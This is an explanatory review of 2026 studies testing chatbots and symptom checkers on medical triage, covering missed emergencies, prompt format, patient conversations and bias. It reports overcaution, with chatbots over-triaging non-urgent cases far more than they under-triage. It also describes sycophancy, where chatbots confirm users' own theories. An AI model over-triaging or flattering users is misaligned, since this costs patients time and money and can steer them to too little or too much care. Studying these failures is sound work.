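When a symptom checker under-triages an emergency, the patient loses time, and in some illnesses lost time means lasting injury or death. The patient bears almost all of this harm. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists severe asthma, severe pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a clot in the lung among the conditions in which under-triage can delay treatment.

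Over-triage usually does less harm per case than under-triage but affects more people. The patient worries, loses hours in a waiting room, may have unnecessary tests and in many countries gets a bill. Other patients wait longer. After one false alarm, a patient may also take the next warning less seriously. Telling someone with a cold to book an appointment and telling them to go to an emergency department are both over-triage, but the second wastes far more time and money.

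### How much caution is reasonable

The right amount of caution depends on how the two costs compare. Let p be the chance that a patient has an emergency, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a needless trip to hospital. Keeping such patients at home costs p × M on average, and sending them in costs (1 − p) × F. Sending them in is therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency department, the tool should send in anyone with more than a 1% chance of an emergency. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Even at 10%, most people just above the threshold don't have an emergency, so a good tool is designed to over-triage some patients.

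False alarms can far outnumber the emergencies a tool catches because emergencies are rare among people at home. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assumed that 0.5% of episodes are life-threatening, or 50 in every 10,000. Suppose a tool recognised 95% of those 50 and wrongly sent people for emergency care in 12% of the other 9,950, the lowest false-alarm rate that Yamin and colleagues found. It would catch about 48 emergencies and cause 1,194 needless trips, or about 25 for each emergency caught.

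Developers have reasons to make their tools more cautious than users would want. Patients and health services pay for needless trips, and hardly anyone traces one back to an app, whereas a missed emergency can lead to a news story or a lawsuit. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) speculate that language models may also learn caution from training text full of stories of people getting worse, or from safety training that penalises risky answers.

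Their results do show a strong lean towards caution. In March 2026 they gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage, meaning they rated a case as too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. However, all of them ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, so they differed mainly in their thresholds for each level. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds and applied them to reworded versions of the same cases, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies. Some of the over-triage may therefore be avoidable without reducing safety, though the researchers did not test the adjusted thresholds on new cases.

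Earlier language models were less cautious. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of 37 emergency department patients and was too cautious for none. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice for eight and was too cautious for one. By contrast, nearly all of GPT-5.2's errors on the Reddit cases were too urgent. Some of that difference comes from the cases, since there are few chances to over-triage people who are already in an emergency department.

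A tool needs no skill to be cautious. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, point out that always recommending the emergency department would miss none of their 25 emergencies. It would also wrongly send in all 25 other cases.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The most widely reported test of 2026 found missed emergencies, the more dangerous error. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began entering cases into ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI announced it on 7 January. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They varied each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, which produced 960 answers. The variations changed whether the patient was Black or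 white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether someone else remarked on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance.

Three doctors set the right level of urgency from clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single right level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that the doctors considered acceptable. The main results come from the first half:

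| Right advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The paper's abstract describes failures as concentrated in these two groups and gives figures of 35% and 48%, which look like failure rates but are the shares triaged correctly.

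The over-triage was mostly mild. In its 83 errors on non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never sent the patient to an emergency department. It over-triaged 95% of non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also had test results or examination findings. People asking about a new sore throat at home can usually provide only symptoms and history.

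The 52% is 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32. All five were for the version of the case with blood results, where it described normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring.

While revising the paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of those patients to the emergency department. Across all six illnesses, it missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. This rate and the 52% for the original two illnesses depend equally on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is more accurate than the other.

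The team concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only two illnesses, but Weilnhammer and colleagues found similar reasoning in psychiatric cases. The chatbots they tested often identified severe deterioration but advised against emergency care because the patient was not suicidal or violent.

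### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

The journal published the reports of its three anonymous peer reviewers, who anticipated much of the later dispute. One worried that four emergency vignettes were too few to support the paper's main claim. The same reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the tool answer freely. After the revision, this reviewer added that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if race, sex and the other variations barely change the output. Another reviewer noted that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT Health.

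Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that the emergency sample was small and that they had tried only one prompt format. They argued that because real users leave things out, they would probably get worse results than tidy written cases do. That is plausible for a single message, but in a conversation a user can supply a missing fact when the tool asks for it.

OpenAI made a similar point. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study did rule these out, because its prompt required the tool to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask something first. But the defence depends on the tool asking questions when it should, and the models that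 Hua and colleagues tested usually didn't.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags or referrals to care less often than both the company's older models and physicians who wrote answers to the same questions. The announcement does not include a rate of missed emergencies, so it does not directly address the Mount Sinai result.

### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt format mattered. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations.

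In one condition, they copied the original prompt exactly. In another, they rewrote each case in a patient's words, keeping every fact, and let the model answer freely. In the third, the models got the rewritten case but had to reply with a single letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched each free answer, including their own, to one of the four levels. They went by the answer's main recommendation and ignored any "if this happens" advice. The table shows how many of 12 answers advised going to the emergency department, with two figures where the judging models disagreed.

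| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with blood results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free answers produced nearly the same under-triage rate as the original study, but in every miss the model had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the judging models classed as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Calling this a missed emergency is harsh, because a patient with a meter could follow the plan in minutes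 and one without a meter should go straight to hospital.

ChatGPT Health missed one of the same four basic vignettes, so the 17% should be compared with 25% rather than with ChatGPT Health's 52%. The 25% is based on only four answers.

Free answers can also score better. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the five models on an asthma case of their own. Three of the models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. In the first version of their paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but they withdrew that claim after testing the original vignettes.

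The format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's results either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variations of the original asthma case without measurements, in the original format. It recommended the emergency department every time, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so once. The choice of model evidently mattered too. Ramaswamy's team recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini.

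### Does "be seen today" miss an asthma emergency?

The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The fuller version adds an oxygen level of 93–94%, a peak flow (how fast the patient can blow air out) at 62% of their personal best, and slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring.

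Ramaswamy and colleagues regard these findings together as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health called the carbon dioxide an early sign of poor ventilation but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It chose "within 24–48 hours" in 13 of 16 answers, and a two-day wait is very hard to defend with those measurements. Still, carbon dioxide is measured from a blood sample, normally in a hospital or clinic, so a patient who has the result is probably not at home deciding whether to seek care.

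Without the measurements, the case is harder to judge. The models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested typically told the patient to go to an urgent care clinic or emergency department within hours. A physician on that team rated the sampled answer as safe and disagreed that the case was an emergency. One physician's disagreement does not overturn a standard that three others set from guidelines, but it shows that the right answer is less certain than the percentages make it appear.

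Whether the advice is good enough depends on what the patient does next. A patient told at ten in the morning to "be seen today" may reach a clinic by noon, where someone can measure their oxygen and treat them. At nine in the evening the clinics may be closed, and a patient who takes "today" to mean "first thing tomorrow" will spend the night with an attack that the inhaler isn't controlling. "Go now if it worsens" also depends on an exhausted and possibly sleeping patient noticing the change. Same-day advice is defensible if it sets a deadline in hours, says where to go when clinics are closed and names the signs of worsening, but without those details it could well miss the emergency.

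"See a doctor within 24–48 hours" is weaker than same-day advice because it lets the patient wait two nights. The four-letter scale had no option between that and going to the emergency department immediately, so a model that would have recommended same-day care had to choose one or the other. The same-day advice from other models doesn't justify ChatGPT Health's choice. But the letter it chose doesn't prove that it would have told a real patient to wait two days, since it recommended "prompt" care in several of its explanations.

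The two papers show that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with this prompt, usually failed to send this asthma patient to the emergency department, and that the measured rate for other models can triple when the format changes. Neither team held a conversation with a tool or followed real patients, so the papers don't show how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also collected new answers for each format, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judging models scored it. They propose an experiment with scripted patient replies, so that a tool can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice.

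### Later tests

Newer models have mostly missed fewer emergencies, though none of these tests used ChatGPT Health. The three models in the July test by Yamin and colleagues missed few or none of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai vignettes. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the full set of 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68% of the non-urgent cases it answered. It also declined to choose a level in 65 answers, all about less urgent cases without test results. This may be sensible when information is missing, but the test's four lettered answers don't include declining to choose.

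Xiao and colleagues avoided two faults of the Mount Sinai test by letting the models answer freely and using a five-level scale that separated same-day care from care within a few days. In July 2026 they put 150 respiratory questions, 50 of them emergencies, to three chatbots. Physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The 8% is only four cases, but chatbots evidently still miss emergencies when they can answer without having to choose a letter.

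The urology test by Cai and colleagues, from August 2026, gave better results. Six models answered freely, three times per case, and recognised 93% to 100% of emergencies. They were much worse at recognising when someone could stay at home, which they got right in 52% to 88% of answers. Conditions such as a twisted testicle have striking symptoms, which may make them easier to recognise than a worsening asthma attack.

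### When someone plays the symptoms down

People often consult a symptom checker after a friend or relative has told them not to worry. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect by adding remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to half the prompts, though some of the remarks raised alarm instead. The triage advice differed from the tool's baseline in 8 of 240 answers without a remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The odds ratio calculated from those totals is about 4.5. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each vignette.

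The effect also appeared only in cases where the doctors accepted two levels of urgency, and 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the acceptable range. Of all 40 changes, with or without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. In urgent cases and emergencies with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test therefore shows that a remark can change a borderline decision, but not that a friend's reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

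Such a remark affected other tools differently. Jia and colleagues found that it had no effect on OpenEvidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus the 16 variations of the asthma case without measurements. It recommended the emergency department in only seven, and its advice varied most when the prompt included such a remark.

### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without medical findings, and tested each version in 16 variations. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, and in none when the prompt added normal blood results.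 This is a clear fault, because blood results don't show whether someone is in danger from suicidal thoughts.

The researchers also describe the banner as inverted, appearing more often for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The evidence for that is weaker. The banner appeared in 23 of 96 answers about active suicidal thoughts without a method and in 16 of 96 with one, but all the appearances in each group came from a single scenario. "Erratic" is a better description, and that is still a serious problem because nobody can rely on a safeguard that comes and goes without a discernible reason.

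The platform adds the banner separately from the written answer, so an answer may address the danger even when no banner appears. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a benchmark from September 2026, assessed the answers themselves. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### Errors across groups of patients

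A tool could be safe on average and still miss more emergencies in one group than in another. In the ChatGPT Health test, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at urgent and emergency cases with one right answer and found under-triage in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the data were consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. A study would need nearly 2,900 independent answers per group to reliably detect a real gap of 2.7 points, and this one had 112 per group.

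In the ketoacidosis case with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. With so few answers, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The finding is still a reason to repeat the test with many more emergencies, especially as the researchers cite earlier work in which general language models changed their recommendations with a patient's race or sex.

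There is even less evidence on language and age. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists children and languages other than English among the subjects for future work. The urology test was entirely in Chinese, so its good results show that current models can recognise some emergencies in that language. But Cai and colleagues did not run the same cases in English, so the results can't show whether Chinese speakers get better or worse advice than English speakers. The benchmark on late-life depression found under-triage in 10% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of Doubao's, but it included no younger patients, so it can't show whether older people get better or worse advice than younger people.

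## The conversation between patient and tool

A tool is usually less accurate when it has to get the case from a patient than when it receives a vignette, which contains the whole case in one message. A person at home types whatever seems important and may leave out the fact that matters most.

### The same cases with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy in an experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had led to their choice.

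Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider, and a condition on any list counted as relevant. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide which facts to mention.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

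| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

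The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, though they named one in somewhat under half of their answers. They were also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all answers on level of care were right, and people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

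On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in only about a third. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 69% of conversations on average, which accounts for roughly 26 points of the drop. At least another 34 points were lost because, in about half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one.

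Participants had trouble telling which of the chatbots' suggestions were relevant. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions that participants named at the end, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the drop. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and wrong conditions were not penalised. This favours long lists, but participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose one of five options. On that measure, the drop was smaller, from 56% for the models alone to 43% for participants using them, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

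A model's score on complete cases also poorly predicted how well it did with people. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation. Even so, its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

### What went wrong in the transcripts

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, whether or not the chatbot asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although the scenario text included all of this.

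The chatbots also made mistakes. Two of them first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. Two others focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. Some participants noticed errors. One person with the kidney stone scenario corrected a misreading by Llama 3 and reached the right conclusion.

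Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models playing the part of patients. When the team replaced its participants with simulated patients, they named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57%, well above the results for people. Whether simulated patients named a relevant condition in a given scenario also did not predict whether people would. The simulated patients may have been better than people at describing their symptoms.

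### Old models and imaginary symptoms

One objection to the experiment is that all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that real users would get better results as a consequence. When given the complete case, the models already scored 95% on suggesting conditions, so more medical knowledge could add little. Most of the improvement would have to come from asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

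In Google's SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues gave later Gemini models the finished transcripts of conversations that an older one had conducted. The later models' suggestions were only slightly more accurate, but this test can't show whether they would have asked different questions. The CARE-BENCH results from August 2026 suggest that newer models still usually fail to ask questions when they should.

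Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They received £2.25 for taking part and a wrong answer couldn't harm them, whereas someone with real chest pain has a strong reason to read carefully. They also couldn't answer a question that the scenario didn't cover. On the other hand, they had the important facts in writing, while a real patient must notice and remember symptoms. Fear and pain could make a person more or less careful. The objection is a good reason to study real patients, but it doesn't show that they would do better.

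### Interviewing the patient first

Breda and colleagues did study people with real symptoms. Their experiment on Fitbit users ran from June 2025 to April 2026 and compared these five versions of a chatbot, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Version | Questions | When it suggested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | No instruction to ask any | Whenever the model chose to |
| Fixed standard | A set list from medical history-taking | At the end |
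| Flexible standard | The same topics, without irrelevant questions | At the end |
| Open, with running list | Chosen by the model | After every answer |
| Open, with final list | Chosen by the model | At the end |

The interviewing versions could ask no more than two questions at a time, and most had to suggest conditions after no more than six exchanges. The two that used standard questions had the right condition among their five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. This difference could be due to chance. On average, the interviewing versions did 28% better than the user-led version, which was therefore right in about 59% of cases if the difference is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

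Two sample conversations from the study show how much a chatbot's results depend on its exchange with the user. One user first reported "Urgent need to pee", pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine. Over four rounds of short questions, the chatbot asked when the symptoms had started, how bad the pain was, what relieved it and whether the user had a fever. It ranked a urinary infection first, which matched the diagnosis the user later reported.

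The other user typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and what other symptoms there were, and the user answered "Headache". After more questions, the user added that the fatigue had lasted a year. The questions were sensible, but they came in long lists, and the user left most of them unanswered. The chatbot then gave a general list of causes and advised seeing a doctor. The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The chatbot's list had included thyroid disorders, but a clinician judged that the conversation contained too little information to support the diagnosis.

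### How far the SymptomAI result goes

The accuracy figures depend on participants' reports of what a clinician had diagnosed. People can misremember a diagnosis, and clinicians can be wrong. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and someone whose cough cleared up in a week would usually have none to report. Others had lived with a condition for years and already knew which symptoms to mention, which makes the condition easier for a chatbot to identify.

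Breda and colleagues also removed conversations that a Gemini model judged impossible to assess medically and those in which the user wrote fewer than ten words. These exclusions make sense for comparing lists of conditions, but they leave out the people who told the chatbot least. Accuracy across all conversations would probably be lower.

The design may also have disadvantaged the user-led version. The researchers told the interviewing versions to finish with five possible conditions, but told the user-led version only to provide a list. For a supplementary analysis, they had to create lists for user-led conversations that had ended without one. Longer lists may therefore account for some of the 28%, but the extra information from the interview more likely explains most of it.

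The study also compared the chatbot with doctors. For 517 conversations, two doctors read the transcript without the chatbot's suggestions and each listed five conditions. Another doctor then ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put the chatbot's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. But when the doctors felt confident in their own list, they did about as well as the chatbot. They also could not ask their own questions or examine the patients. The result shows that the model is good at interpreting a transcript, which is only part of what a doctor does in a consultation.

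The SymptomAI researchers measured the accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions before the user has to choose among five of them. They did not measure what participants decided to do. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the right condition often came up in the conversation but was missing from the person's answer. A better interview could therefore improve the suggestions a great deal but people's decisions much less.

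The chatbot's accuracy seems to depend only a little on who the patient is. It was somewhat more accurate for older people, women and people with advanced degrees. Breda and colleagues suggest that older people have more experience of illness and know better which symptoms to report. Accuracy did not vary with how people rated their own medical literacy.

### Getting people to answer the questions

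Even good questions from a chatbot don't help if people ignore them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by another Google team, examined this in four studies with 163 people in the United States, who each brought their own health question. The team called its chatbot the Wayfinding AI, and one version of SymptomAI later used a variant of it.

Ten people first tried two versions of the chatbot. One answered at once and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred to wait for the answer, and all ten replied to at least some of the questions.

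In the next study, the chatbot gave longer answers, with its questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one participant in ten answered a question directly. The others asked something new or moved to a related topic, often because they hadn't noticed the questions or had taken them as something to think about. One called them "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet participants said they liked the long answers, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have kept the design that stopped most of them from answering its questions.

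Sayres and colleagues therefore put the questions in the main column of the screen and the best answer so far in a column beside it. In the final study, 130 people tried this version, called the Wayfinding AI, and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Conversations about the cause of symptoms also averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI, compared with 3.3 with ordinary Gemini.

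Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation than the other chatbot, but when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference for which to use next time. The researchers changed both the chatbot's behaviour and the screen layout, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They also measured satisfaction, not accuracy, so the study shows that people will tolerate an interview and often like it, but not that an interview improves the suggested conditions. The evidence for that comes from SymptomAI.

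### Real patients in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot, on patients of a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient had already booked an urgent appointment and talked to AMIE up to five days before it. A doctor watched every conversation through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. The results came out as a preprint in March 2026 and in The Lancet in October. Schaekermann (2026) announced the Lancet publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

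AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 and kept a running summary of the case, a list of possible conditions and a list of missing information, which it used to choose its next question. Before giving its suggestions, it summarised the case and asked the patient to correct the summary. This lets the patient check for omissions, which is easier than working out in advance what information the chatbot needs.

Of the 114 patients who started, 98 finished the conversation and attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, a panel of doctors reviewed their records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion was right for 56% of patients, and its first three included the right condition for 75%. The doctors who assessed the transcripts rarely found the history inadequate. They marked down AMIE's questions about past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medicines in one.

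Asking more questions didn't always help AMIE. When its final list included the right condition, its suggestions had usually been close to correct from the first exchange, and they became more accurate as the conversation went on. In the other conversations, further exchanges didn't improve its accuracy, but its confidence rose just as much. Doctors make the same mistake when they settle on an explanation too early and ask only about that.

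The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. According to the preprint, they added something in three cases. In one they asked further questions to rule out an emergency, in another they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a summary of the Lancet version, reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

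These results are encouraging, but the patients were not typical of people who consult a chatbot at home. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Patients needed a computer and knew that a doctor was watching. They also had an appointment, so none had to use the chatbot's answer to decide whether to see a doctor. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

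Even in this setting, what patients first report can be misleading. Two people's conversations with AMIE revealed that they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one recorded when they booked. One problem was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. A questionnaire based on the recorded complaint could easily have missed both.

### The feeling of talking to someone

A conversation also changes how people feel about the tool. One participant in the Sayres interviews said that being asked questions felt like talking to a doctor and gave them more confidence in the chatbot. This is reasonable, because a doctor who asks questions is usually paying attention. But a chatbot can ask a question and make poor use of the answer, and the patient can't easily tell.

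Patients in Boston called AMIE empathetic and said it made them feel understood, without the pressure they often felt in a clinic. This can help with gathering facts if patients tell a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to tell a doctor. But fewer than half rated AMIE as honest and trustworthy or felt sure it would keep their information confidential. The doctors who assessed the transcripts rated its empathy higher than the patients did, so expert ratings are a poor substitute for asking patients.

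People may also think well of a tool that hasn't helped them. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Two participants justified their decisions partly by treating the chatbot as a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". These results don't establish whether such impressions lead people to accept wrong advice.

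### Agreement with the user's own theory

Many people come to a chatbot with an explanation already in mind. Several participants in the UK experiment mostly asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The answer is nearly always yes, because stress can contribute to headaches, stomach pain, tiredness and palpitations. A chatbot can therefore give an accurate answer that confirms the person's theory without mentioning a possible bleed or infection.

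Language models are especially prone to this because everything the user has written shapes the next answer. They also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The doctors who supervised AMIE worried that a chatbot could reinforce an anxious patient's fears by treating each new worry as reasonable. Sycophancy could therefore lead people to seek too little care or too much, depending on what they already believe.

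Neither study measured how often this happens. Bean and colleagues noticed the leading questions in their sample of 30 conversations but did not test whether they made the final answers worse, and the supervisors in Boston were describing a possible risk. In the ChatGPT Health test, a friend's remark could shift borderline triage advice, which suggests that opinions in a prompt can influence the answer. Researchers could test this by giving a chatbot the same symptoms with no theory, with a harmless theory and with a frightening one.

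A question-based app largely avoids the problem because it gives users nowhere to enter their own theory. It asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, whatever they think the cause is. Chatbot users can get some of the same protection by describing their symptoms first and asking what else could explain them.

### The effort of explaining

Describing an illness in writing takes work. The supervisors in Boston noted that older patients needed more time because many typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and past illnesses to enter. The study excluded people without a suitable computer, so it probably understates the problem. About 40,000 people enrolled in the SymptomAI study, and fewer than 14,000 completed a conversation. Some of the others may have had no symptoms to report, but many people evidently sign up for such a tool and don't finish using it.

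Each extra question therefore makes it more likely that the user will give up before the end. If a chatbot needs eight answers and the user stops after five, the last three questions go unanswered. Tapping "yes" or "no" in an app is easier than writing a sentence, but an app that asks 30 questions can be just as tiring. The questions that could change the triage advice should come first, even if a doctor would normally leave some of them until later.

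### When the patient leaves out the decisive symptom

Two conversations with GPT-4o in the UK experiment show how leaving out one detail can change the chatbot's advice. Both participants had the scenario of the student at the cinema, who has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told them to seek emergency care. The other didn't mention this, and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

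The chatbot's advice was dangerous even given only the symptoms the user reported, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. The sudden onset, which the user left out, should have been decisive, and a single question about how the headache began would probably have revealed it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that question is worth. Suppose that 5% of people with these symptoms have a bleed, and that the headache starts suddenly in 80% of people with a bleed and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 such people, 40 with a bleed and 95 without one would report a sudden start. The chance of a bleed is then:

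- 30% if the patient says that the headache started suddenly (40 of 135)
- 5% if nobody asks and the patient doesn't mention it (50 of 1,000)
- about 1% if the patient says that it came on gradually (10 of 865)

A question-based app can distinguish an unmentioned symptom from an absent one because it records "not asked" and "no" separately. In free chat, the model has only the text and can easily treat an unmentioned symptom as absent. In this example, that mistake would lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, when the true answer would have raised it to 30%.

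Fixed questions help only if they include the right one. SymptomAI's standard list covers where the symptoms are, when they started, how severe they are, and what makes them better or worse, among other topics. It doesn't include how quickly they came on. The student could truthfully say the headache started "Friday night", and the chatbot would still miss the warning sign, which is how suddenly it came on. An app with headache-specific questions could ask whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, but only if its makers had thought to include that question.

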